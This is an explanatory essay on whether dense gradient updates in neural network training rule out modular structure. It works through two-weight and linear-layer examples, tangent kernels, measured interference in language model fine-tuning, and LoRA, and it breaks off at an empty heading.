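# Whether dense gradient updates imply that trained networks lack modular structure

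## The argument from dense updates, and what it would have to show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training starts with weights that are close to random and improves them in many small steps, each of which changes nearly every weight.

A dense update changes nearly every parameter, even if only slightly. Some people infer from dense updates that a trained network has no modules, meaning parts that can be changed or removed with little effect on what the rest of the network does. They reason that if everything the network learned went into every weight, no behaviour can have its own location where someone could find, correct or remove it. The inference matters in practice because correcting a single false fact in a language model, or removing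 a dangerous skill, is far easier if the model has modules.

### What happens in a training step

The loss measures a network's error during training as a single number, which is high when the network's outputs are far from the desired ones. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

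The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. In each training step, gradient descent multiplies every slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter. Backpropagation computes the slopes by running the network forwards on some examples and then working back from the loss, layer by layer. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes it as an efficient way to compute the gradient for all parameters simultaneously, even in very large networks.

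A method that computes a slope for every parameter could still return mostly zeros. To see why it doesn't, take a single layer y = Wx, where x is the list of numbers coming in, y the list going out, and W a grid of weights. In an ordinary dense network, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so W holds a weight for every pair. Write δ for the error signal, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs y. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a tiny amount ε raises output i by ε times x_j and leaves the other outputs of the layer alone. The loss therefore changes by δ_i x_j ε, which gives

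∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j, or for the whole grid, ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ.

This is an outer product, a grid in which each entry is one error value times one input. With inputs (2, 0, −1) and error signal (0.5, −0.3), the two rows of the gradient are (1, 0, −0.5) and (−0.6, 0, 0.3). The middle column is all zeros because the second input is zero, and in general an entry is zero only if its input or its error value is zero.

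In a language model, neither factor is often zero. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the error signal at the model's output as the model's probability minus one for the correct token, and the model's probability for every other token. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, so the signal starts with no zero entries. Each earlier layer receives a weighted mixture of the later layer's signal, and a mixture of many non-zero numbers is rarely exactly zero. The gradient is also a sum of outer products, one for each token in the training text, so an entry is zero only where every term is zero or the terms cancel. In measurements on language models, about 99% of gradient entries are non-zero.

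Density measures how many entries change, but the same formula shows that most of them do not change independently. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has almost 16.8 million entries, but for a single token the 8,192 numbers in x and δ determine the gradient for all of them. Katz and colleagues prove that a text of n tokens yields a gradient of rank at most n, meaning that it is a sum of at most n column-times-row products.

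### What the optimiser adds, and where the zeros are

Large models seldom train by plain gradient descent. A common choice is Adam, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. It moves the parameter against m by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v removes most differences of scale. On the first step, after the standard correction for averages that start at zero, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 and a weight with a gradient of 0.000001 both move by almost exactly the learning rate. Slopes that would hardly count under plain gradient descent become full-sized moves.

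The averaging in m is a form of momentum that carries old gradients forward, so a weight can move on a step where its gradient is zero. Weight decay, a common addition, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step regardless of the examples, so a change caused only by decay is unrelated to any behaviour. Both make updates denser without making the current examples relevant to more of the network.

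Some parameters do get a gradient of exactly zero. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (Chindemi and Grewe, 2026) gives two cases. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its summed input is negative, and it then passes back no gradient. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, and each expert gets gradients only from the inputs that reach it. A token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, also gets no gradient from its use as input if the token is not in the batch. These exceptions are limited, because a unit that is inactive on one token is often active on another in the same batch, and many models use one embedding table for both input and output, so the softmax error at the output reaches every entry. Momentum and weight decay can also change parameters whose gradient is zero, unless the software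 skips them.

### The argument, step by step

Written out, the argument begins like this:

1. Backpropagation yields a non-zero gradient for nearly every parameter at nearly every step.
2. The optimiser therefore changes nearly every parameter at every step, whatever the examples in that step were about.
3. The finished network is its starting weights plus the sum of all those changes, so nearly every weight carries a contribution from the training of every behaviour.

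The first three premises concern only how the weights changed during training. To reach a conclusion about modules, the argument needs a fourth premise that connects those changes to the trained network's structure. People who use the argument tend to leave this premise out, and different choices of it produce different arguments.

- The exclusion version adds that a weight with a contribution from every behaviour's training serves every behaviour. It concludes that dense updates rule modules out.
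- The likelihood version adds that a process which changes everything at once, with no pressure to keep functions apart, will seldom end with them apart. It concludes that modules are unlikely.
- The interference version adds that moving the weights on which a behaviour depends must alter that behaviour. It concludes that a training step for one behaviour must disturb others.

How much each version of the argument has to prove depends on which of two senses of "modular" it uses. A network is modular in parameters if different behaviours depend on different, identifiable sets of individual weights. It is modular in function if different behaviours can change separately, whether or not they share weights.

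The functional sense has a precedent in experimental psychology, where Sternberg (1999) proposed treating parts of a mental process as modules if they are separately modifiable. The evidence is a pair of selective influences, in which one manipulation affects part A but not part B, and another affects B but not A. This test doesn't require knowing where in the brain A and B are. The equivalent for a language model would be one round of training that changes its arithmetic but not its French, and another that changes its French but not its arithmetic.

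A network can be modular in one sense but not the other because individual weights and neurons are only one basis, or set of directions, for describing it. Suppose one computation produces a number a and another produces a number b, and two neurons hold a + b and a − b. Each neuron carries both numbers, so silencing either neuron damages both numbers. But half the sum of the two neurons is a and half their difference is b, so one can erase a exactly while keeping b.

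Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found such a case in small recurrent networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They took two unrelated tasks, searched for a part of the network's activity serving each, deleted one part at a time, and scored how selectively each deletion hurt its own task. In networks with the tanh activation function, a smooth curve that levels off at both ends, splitting the network by individual neurons scored 0.00. Rotating the axes before splitting raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear change of basis raised it to 0.47. The experiment concerns neurons and their activity, so it does not settle how the weights divide. Chindemi and Grewe stress that a tidy internal representation does not by itself identify the parameters that produce it, or show that anyone could modify them selectively.

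Distinguishing the two senses exposes two problems with the exclusion version. Its premises are about individual weights, but its conclusion denies modules in every basis. Even for individual weights, it conflates what changed a weight with what depends on it. Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs is trained to copy each input to its own output, and the inputs vary independently with mean zero and variance one. For half the squared error, averaged over the data, the gradient is W − I, where I is the grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If all four weights start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, each step changes all four, moving the diagonal weights towards 1 and shrinking the two cross-connections by a tenth. After a hundred steps, the cross-connections are about 0.00001. All hundred updates were dense, yet the resulting layer is modular in parameters. This task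 is separable and its parts line up with the weights, which can't be assumed of a language model, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that dense updates make modular structure impossible.

The claim that dense updates make modular structure unlikely is still tenable, because it concerns where training usually ends. It is plausible for modularity in parameters, but for modularity in function it needs evidence from trained networks, since dense updates do not settle whether some basis separates the network's functions.

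The interference version denies modularity in function directly, so it doesn't need to connect the two senses of modularity. It does need to show that the effects of a training step add up to a meaningful change in the second behaviour. A step changes millions of weights, and each change may strengthen or weaken that behaviour, so the effects could cancel or be too small to matter. The argument also covers only changes made by ordinary training steps. Even if every such step that improved arithmetic also disturbed French, a more careful edit might still improve arithmetic without disturbing French.

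### Who makes the argument

The argument has no canonical statement and circulates informally, mostly as an aside. Caples and Neuhaus, in an undated note on the forum LessWrong, state the premise as "Gradients smear knowledge everywhere". As a remedy, they propose labeling the training data by topic and keeping only the matching components active for each example, so that knowledge ends up roughly partitioned. They thus treat smearing as a result of current training methods that an engineer could prevent, which amounts to at most the likelihood version of the argument.

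The paper by Chindemi and Grewe comes closest to this argument in the research literature. They use the term "weight entanglement" for the condition in which different parts of a network's function depend on overlapping sets of parameters, so that no one can pick out or modify one part alone. They compare it to an electric motor in which every component contributes to every subfunction, so that one worn component means retuning the whole machine. In their account, backpropagation makes the parameters on every participating pathway eligible for change without first establishing which subfunction needs the correction. But they claim only that backpropagation "does not by itself determine how parameters should be organized", which leaves open that something else might. They also do not want to eliminate shared parameters, because sharing lets a network exploit what its tasks have in common.

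Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made an older, related argument in philosophy, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They trained a small network, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge sixteen propositions such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. They then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a conventional model of memory, one could point to the part that encodes the added proposition. But the differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and Ramsey and colleagues concluded that neither network has separate parts for separate beliefs.

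The exclusion version rests on an inference from scattered weight differences to the absence of separable parts. The evidence for this inference is thin. The second network was trained separately from the first, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with fish or eggs, and with four hidden units for sixteen propositions, many propositions had to share units. Ramsey and colleagues also saw the gap in the logic. A critic had pointed out that a computer may scatter a sentence across its memory and still store it discretely, so that someone who knew the addresses could erase only that sentence. They conceded that a hidden code of this kind might exist in their networks and would "seriously" undermine their case, but replied that it was up to the critic to show that one did.

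Other doubts about modules do not depend on gradients. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post about whether networks learn to run search procedures internally, argues against expecting an optimiser module distinct from the rest of the network. It reasons that a network has a limited number of layers but can pack many computations into the same units, and that heuristics use this space better than a clean search algorithm would. It compares the likely result to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. Someone could accept this argument and think the density of updates irrelevant. In the replies, one reader still expects general problem-solving circuits that many other parts of the network use.

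### Why it deserves a serious answer

The best reason to take the argument seriously concerns the loss more than the updates. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which proposes a way to steer where a network learns things, starts from the fact that an ordinary loss depends only on a network's inputs and outputs, not on the mechanism in between. Two networks that give the same answers therefore get the same loss, even if one keeps its functions separate and the other mixes them thoroughly.

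This holds exactly for two consecutive linear layers. If the first multiplies by W₁ and the second by W₂, one can insert any invertible matrix R and its inverse between them, because (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁) = W₂W₁. The network computes the same function for every choice of R, and nearly every choice spreads each intermediate quantity over all the units. The few choices that keep each quantity in its own units have the same loss as the rest, so the loss gives training no reason to favor them.

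This argument is limited because where the loss doesn't depend on the choice of basis, other parts of training can still influence it. The activation function is one. When Saha and colleagues used softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, instead of tanh, the two tasks separated even at the level of single neurons, with a score of 0.59. Adam may be another, since it rescales each coordinate separately and so does not treat all bases alike. Caples and Neuhaus recount that Anthropic researchers, after ruling out other explanations, hypothesized that this rescaling explains why a few dimensions of a language model's internal activity grow far larger than the rest.

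The other limit is that some mixing comes from the subject matter. *Gradient Routing* notes that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the ability to build one may necessarily harm general biological knowledge. No training method, dense or sparse, would make those two capabilities fully independent.

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating network weights as data that AI models can generate, cites work suggesting that gradient-based training itself produces latent modular structure. It adds that the boundaries of these modules are not local in raw parameter coordinates, which fits a network that is modular in function better than one that is modular in parameters. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) changes the training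 objective to favour modularity, with one incentive for each input to concentrate on a few groups of neurons and another for different inputs to use different groups. Specialised modules appeared even in dense training, but these modules became dependent on each other, whereas sparse training produced modules that could work alone.

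## A two-weight model in which dense steps leave a second behaviour untouched

A network with two weights is enough to test whether a dense update must disturb behaviours other than the one being trained. The network takes a pair of numbers x = (x₁, x₂) and outputs w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w = (w₁, w₂) are its weights. Both weights start at zero. Behaviour A is to output 1 for the input a = (0.8, 0.6), and behaviour B is to output −1 for the input b = (0.6, −0.8). Neither input contains a zero, so each behaviour depends on both weights.

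### One step on A

The loss for A is half the squared error, ½(w·a − 1)². Its gradient is the error times the input, (w·a − 1)a. The output starts at 0, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (−0.8, −0.6). With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent subtracts half of this gradient from the weights, moving them to (0.4, 0.3). Both weights change, so the update is dense. A's output rises to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.5, halfway to its target. B's output is unchanged at 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.

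The change in the first weight raised B's output by 0.24, and the change in the second lowered it by 0.24. The two effects also cancel at every later step, because each gradient step on A moves the weights along a, which is at right angles to b (their inner product is zero). No number of steps on A can therefore change B, and steps on B leave A unchanged for the same reason. Training on both A and B ends at w = a − b = (0.2, 1.4), where A's output is 1 and B's is −1.

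A sparse update can cause more interference than a dense one, where interference means that a step taken to improve the output on one input changes the output on another. If only the first weight moves, by 0.4, A's output rises to 0.32, but B's rises to 0.24, away from its target.

The effect on B also depends on the optimiser. Adam rescales the gradient, so its step approaches one that depends only on the sign of each slope. Such a step moves both weights by the full learning rate, to (0.5, 0.5), and shifts B's output by −0.1. This is towards B's target only by chance, because the step did not depend on B. If the target had been 1, the same step would have moved the output away from it.

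| Change from (0, 0) | New weights | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step on A | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0 |
| First weight only | (0.4, 0) | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Sign-only step on A | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The trained weights w = (0.2, 1.4) are modular in function but not in parameters, because each behaviour depends on both weights. Zeroing the first weight changes A's output from 1 to 0.84 and B's from −1 to −1.12. Zeroing the second leaves outputs of 0.16 and 0.12, which ruins both behaviours. But subtracting the part of w that lies along a, which is (0.8, 0.6), leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which gives an output of 0 for A and still exactly −1 for B. This edit removes only behaviour A, although it changes both weights, as the dense steps do.

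### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

The numbers p = w·a and q = w·b describe the same weights along different axes, with all lengths and angles unchanged. In these coordinates, the gradient step on A moves (p, q) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), a sparse update. The change to the first weight alone moves (p, q) from (0, 0) to (0.32, 0.24), a dense one. Whether an update is sparse therefore depends on the basis as well as on the update.

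Any single update is sparse in a basis that has an axis along it, so finding such a basis shows little. Finding one basis in which the updates for many behaviours are all sparse and fall on different axes is more informative. With two weights, only two behaviours can have separate axes. If a third behaviour, C, has the input (1, 0), which equals 0.8a + 0.6b, the gradient step that raises A's output by 0.5 also raises C's by 0.4.

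A and C can still be changed separately despite this overlap. Suppose C's target is −1 and the model is trained on A and C alone. Each step on one disturbs the other, but repeated training on both settles at w = (−1, 3), which gets both right. Lowering the second weight from 3 to 4/3 then takes A's output to 0 and leaves C's at −1, because the change is at right angles to C's input instead of along A's. This edit is larger than the earlier one that deleted A (length 1.67 instead of 1), and it would have to be larger still if the two inputs were more alike. So interference between ordinary training steps means that separating the behaviours takes a larger edit, but it doesn't rule separation out.

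### The tangent kernel

A real network's output is not a simple inner product of weights and input, but for a small enough step it behaves almost as if it were. Write f(x) for the output on input x, and ∇f(x) for the list of slopes of that output with respect to every parameter. A small change Δθ in the parameters changes the output on another input x′ by about ∇f(x′)·Δθ. A gradient step on x is Δθ = −η e ∇f(x), where η is the learning rate and e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output (for half the squared error, the output minus the target). Putting the two together gives

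Δf(x′) ≈ −η e K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name. K is a sum with one term for each parameter. In the two-weight model ∇f(x) is x, so K(a, b) = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 and the formula is exact. A dense update changes most weights, so unchanged weights remove few terms from the sum. But interference depends on the total, and positive and negative terms can cancel.

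If the two gradients have equal length, the ratio of the effect on x′ to the effect on x is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for gradients in opposite directions. Researchers commonly use it to measure interference.

The formula covers one small step of plain gradient descent. For Adam, the actual weight change replaces the gradient, as in (0.5, 0.5)·(0.6, −0.8) = −0.1. The kernel can also change over many steps. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but it varies in a finite network, so two behaviours that do not interfere now may interfere later.

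The approximation is more trustworthy for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a tangent kernel when it is explicitly regularised to keep the weights close to their original values. Under the same approximation, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* proves that for a whole fine-tuning run on one task to leave a second task unaffected, the total weight change must be at right angles to the output gradients for every input of the second task. It is not enough for the changes in output to average zero across those inputs, because some outputs could rise while others fall.

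### Why random directions hardly overlap, and why gradients are not random

The inputs a and b are at right angles by construction, but two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. For two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, the inner product is a sum of n terms, each about 1/n in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. These terms mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √n times the size of one term, or 1/√n. More precisely, the angle's deviation from a right angle, multiplied by √n, approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows, a result that *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) traces to the mathematician Émile Borel. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) extends the analysis to the angles among many random vectors.

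A typical cosine is therefore about 0.7 in two dimensions, 0.001 in a million and 0.00003 in a billion. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) explains that a space of n dimensions holds at most n directions exactly at right angles, but when n is large it holds many more that are nearly at right angles. If the gradients for different behaviours pointed in random directions, dense updates to a model with a billion weights would hardly interfere with each other.

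Vectors from trained networks are not random, though. Luisto compared the 768-dimensional embeddings of different tokens in GPT-2, an early language model, and found an average cosine of 0.27. Random vectors with that many dimensions would have cosines averaging zero, with a typical magnitude of 0.036.

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that gradients also align with a few directions, those in which the loss curves most sharply. If gradients were confined to ten directions, chance overlaps would be about 0.3 however many weights the network had. But these directions may not matter most for learning. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that training stalls when confined to those directions and still works when they are removed. Overlap between raw gradients could therefore overstate how much the lasting changes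 to the weights interfere with each other.

Gradients also don't overlap where a person would expect. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), the format of the answers mattered more than the task. Gradients from different datasets aligned closely when the answers had the same format, such as a single letter, and hardly at all when the formats differed. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2 7B and found that similarity between their embeddings was a poor predictor of similarity between their gradients. Different wordings of one task do share much of their gradient. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.543 in Llama 3.2 1B, though the wordings still pulled some weights in opposite directions, most often in the first layers.

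A cosine near zero also needs careful interpretation, because chance alone would produce one in a large model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) addressed this by using only the 1,000 dimensions that alignment training had changed most. In the final layers, gradients from new training examples had cosines of about 0.10 to 0.12, over those dimensions, with the direction that would undo the alignment training. Such an overlap would be undetectable if measured over all the weights.

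### Deep linear networks

The two-weight model has a single layer, so it cannot show what happens when layers train together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the learning dynamics of a network with two layers and no activation function, y = W₂W₁x. This network can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

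They began by splitting the correlations between inputs and desired outputs into modes, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. A mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and its strength s is how strongly the data link the two. Let g and h be the strengths with which the first and second layers currently carry a mode. Training then follows

τ dg/dt = h(s − gh) and τ dh/dt = g(s − gh),

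where τ is one divided by the learning rate. If g and h start equal, their product c = gh obeys τ dc/dt = 2c(s − c), and the solution is

c(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/c₀),

where c₀ is the starting value. Each mode rises along an S-shaped curve from c₀ to s. No other mode appears in its equation, so it learns at the same pace whatever the others are doing. Stronger modes learn faster. With τ = 1 and c₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.32, when a mode of strength 1 has reached only 12% of its final value.

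As a mode grows, it adds a multiple of a column-times-row product to each weight matrix. This product normally has no zero entries, so nearly every weight changes. Suppose the column and the row are both the vector a from the two-weight model. The product then has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), so all four weights change. Multiplying the product by b gives (0, 0), so the response to b stays the same.

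The solution rests on several assumptions:

- The loss is squared error, and the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous.
- The inputs are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance.
- The starting weights already line up with the modes, and each mode has its own direction among the hidden units, at right angles to the others.

Without the last assumption, further terms in the equations connect the modes. These terms push the first-layer weights of one mode and the second-layer weights of another towards right angles, so here dense gradients separate the modes. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation in simulations of linear networks starting from small random weights. It also worked reasonably well for a tanh network on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem and that the solutions should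 fail once a network becomes strongly nonlinear.

Independent modes also need not correspond to independent behaviours. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, used a version of the solution that allows some correlated inputs. Their networks had to turn a description of an object into directions for reaching it. The description contained reusable features, such as size, shape and colour, and a label unique to that object. A network would handle new objects well if it worked out the reusable part of the answer from the reusable features alone. Ordinary deep linear networks never learned to do this on any dataset in the family, because the modes in the data mixed the two kinds of feature. Networks built from separate modules succeeded only when the division between modules exactly matched the division in the data.

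Both models, like the copying layer described earlier, are counterexamples to the exclusion version of the argument, but they don't show how modular a large language model is. Finding out how much dense steps interfere in practice requires measurement.

### Interference measured in language models

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extends the one-step formula to models that output probabilities. The change in the log-probability of an answer is again the product of the learning rate, an error term and the tangent kernel, with one more factor that converts the network's raw scores into log-probabilities. The paper illustrates this with a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of a 9 and hardly changes the output for images that look different.

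Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to various answers to 500 of the prompts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on given example answers, rephrasings of the trained answer became slightly more probable at first, although the model never trained on them. Scrambled versions of the answer became less probable throughout. Correct answers to other training questions kept becoming more probable, even as responses to the wrong question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why fine-tuning increases some hallucinations, in which the model answers one question with material it learned for another. Their analysis assumes that one example's relative influence on others stays fairly stable during training, which they checked in both settings.

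Some interference arises because a model's output probabilities must sum to one, rather than because of shared weights. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. When it pushes down an answer that was already improbable, most of the freed probability goes to whatever the model already favoured. In one run, the log-probability of the model's top choices rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, while nearly every other tracked answer became less probable. The same effect occurs in simple logistic regression, so it is not a sign that a network lacks modules.

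Overlap can also be useful, because a model with no interference between examples would have to learn each one separately. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), sorts pairs of training examples into interchangeable pairs, which teach nearly the same thing, orthogonal pairs, which barely affect each other, and contradictory pairs, in which learning one damages the other. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that gradients shared between examples lead language models to solutions that generalise.

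Harmful overlap is nevertheless large during pretraining, the initial training on general text. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on individual tokens. Their measure of interference is

D = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / sum of the |changes in loss|.

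D is 0 if every token improves and close to 1 if gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. Early in training, as progress slowed abruptly, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which means the net improvement shrank from half of the total change to a twentieth. This is the best evidence here for the interference version of the argument, but it concerns tokens, not behaviours. Two texts that continue the same phrase with different words will produce opposing updates however the network is organised.

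How closely gradients from different data align appears to depend on model size. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted 100 examples of an artificial token-comparison task every 100 batches. On the neurons most involved in the task, they measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. The cosine averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 in one with a billion, though in the larger model it still varied by about 0.02 from batch to batch.

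Part of that fall could come from the larger number of weights, which makes chance overlaps smaller. But the larger models also retained more of the task between insertions, which chance overlap does not explain as easily. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the error term. A large model has room to learn the common tasks well, after which its errors on them are small and produce only weak updates. Likewise, in the two-weight model, once A's output reaches 1, its error is zero and further training on A changes neither weight.

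The kind of fine-tuning also matters. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with RL fine-tuning, which rewards some of the model's own outputs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and coding, using a method that restricts each update to low rank. SFT on mathematics alone raised mathematics accuracy from 82.0% to 84.4% but cut logic accuracy from 31.0% to 15.0%. RL on mathematics raised mathematics accuracy to 85.6% and logic accuracy to 33.0%. The cosine similarities between the weight changes for different tasks had magnitudes of roughly 0.1 to 1 after SFT and about 0.00001 after RL.

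Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to how RL scores answers. The model produces several answers to each question, and RL scores each one relative to the group's average, so any part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels. SFT keeps that shared part. The RL updates were also more than 200 times smaller, which would reduce interference whatever their direction.

RL on mathematics raised accuracy on science from 34.9% to 42.5%, a large side effect, so the tiny cosines between updates do not show that RL on one task had no effect on other tasks. The overlap between the mathematics update and the output gradients for science questions determines the effect on science. That effect can be large even when the mathematics update has almost no overlap with a separate science update.

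The same experiments show a conflict like the one between behaviours A and C, whose training steps interfere with each other even though one setting of the weights works for both. When the model was trained with SFT on the four tasks one after another, accuracy ended on average 23.1% below where it started, and accuracy on logic fell to 9.0%. Training on the four tasks mixed together raised accuracy on all of them.

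*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether such damage comes from changes to particular parts of a model. The researchers identified the components important to both of two tasks, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the first task. In every combination of model and tasks, performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from training fewer parameters, but the result suggests that at least part of the interference comes from changes to components that researchers can identify and protect.

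## Low-rank fine-tuning: large changes in behaviour from a few directions

Training on one behaviour can disturb another, and how much it does so depends on both the direction of the weight change and the number of weights that move. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used and efficient way to fine-tune large language models, lets researchers limit the change to a few directions in advance and see how much the behaviour still changes. LoRA also suggests a reply to the argument from dense updates: if one or two directions are enough to teach a model a task, what the model learned has a simple structure, even if nearly every weight moved.

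### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method so that users of a very large model would not have to store a full copy of it for every task. For each weight matrix W that the user wants to adapt, it works as follows:

1. Freeze W, which has d rows and k columns.
2. Add two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, typically between 8 and 64.
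3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so that their product BA is zero and the model starts out unchanged.
4. Compute the layer's output as Wx + (α/r)BAx, where α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition.
5. Run backpropagation as usual, but update only B and A.

After training, the user can add (α/r)BA to W and run the model at its original speed, or store B and A separately as an "adapter" and swap it for another.

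For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, each with 4,096 numbers. LoRA therefore trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one for every 2,048 weights. The weight in row i and column j changes by α b_i a_j, so every weight in the matrix changes unless b or a contains zeros.

The change still has a simple structure. The adapter computes one number from the input, a·x, and adds α(a·x)b to the output, which is always a multiple of the fixed direction b. If the input is at right angles to a, the adapter adds nothing, just as steps along a didn't affect input b in the two-weight model.

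Ordinary training sums column-times-row changes from many tokens, so the total change to a weight matrix can reach full rank. LoRA keeps the total change at rank r or below, however long training lasts.

Low rank and sparsity are independent properties, as four possible changes to the same matrix show:

| Change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | Entries that change | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 1 | 1 |
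| Every entry on the diagonal | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| A column times a row, neither with zeros | 16.8 million | 1 |
| Independent random noise everywhere | 16.8 million | 4,096 |

The diagonal change is sparse but has full rank, which is close to what researchers have reported for RL fine-tuning (discussed in the next section). A typical LoRA change is dense but low in rank.

### Intrinsic dimension

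LoRA grew out of work on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable quantities with which training can still reach a satisfactory solution. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated it for fine-tuning by writing the model's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + P(v),

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those numbers over the whole model. They trained only v, tried lists of different lengths, and looked for the shortest that reached 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to judge whether one sentence paraphrases another. It needed 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same, a task with about a hundred times as many training examples.

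The 90% threshold is lower than it sounds, because guessing already gets about half of such yes-or-no questions right. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the threshold is 81%. Because the map was random, the result shows that good solutions are common enough near the pretrained weights for a small random search space to contain one. It does not identify directions specific to the task.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower in larger models. They interpret pretraining as learning a compressed description of language tasks, so that a better pretrained model needs fewer additional numbers to specify a new task.

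Hu and colleagues hypothesised from this that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank", and tested the idea on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They adapted two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of the model that moves information between tokens. On a task of turning questions into database queries, rank 1 reached 73.4% accuracy, rank 64 reached 73.5% and full fine-tuning reached 73.8%, differences within the usual variation between runs. A single direction (rank 1) was not enough when they adapted only one type of attention matrix, reaching 68.8% compared with 70.5% at rank 4. They also did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language not used in pretraining.

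Their comparison of an adapter with the matrix it modified suggests why so few directions can have a large effect. The pretrained matrix had a strength of 0.32 along the directions that a rank-4 adapter used, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random ones. The adapter's strength was 6.91, about twenty times that of the pretrained matrix in the same directions. The adapter seems to have amplified something that the model already represented but hardly used.

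### How few numbers are enough

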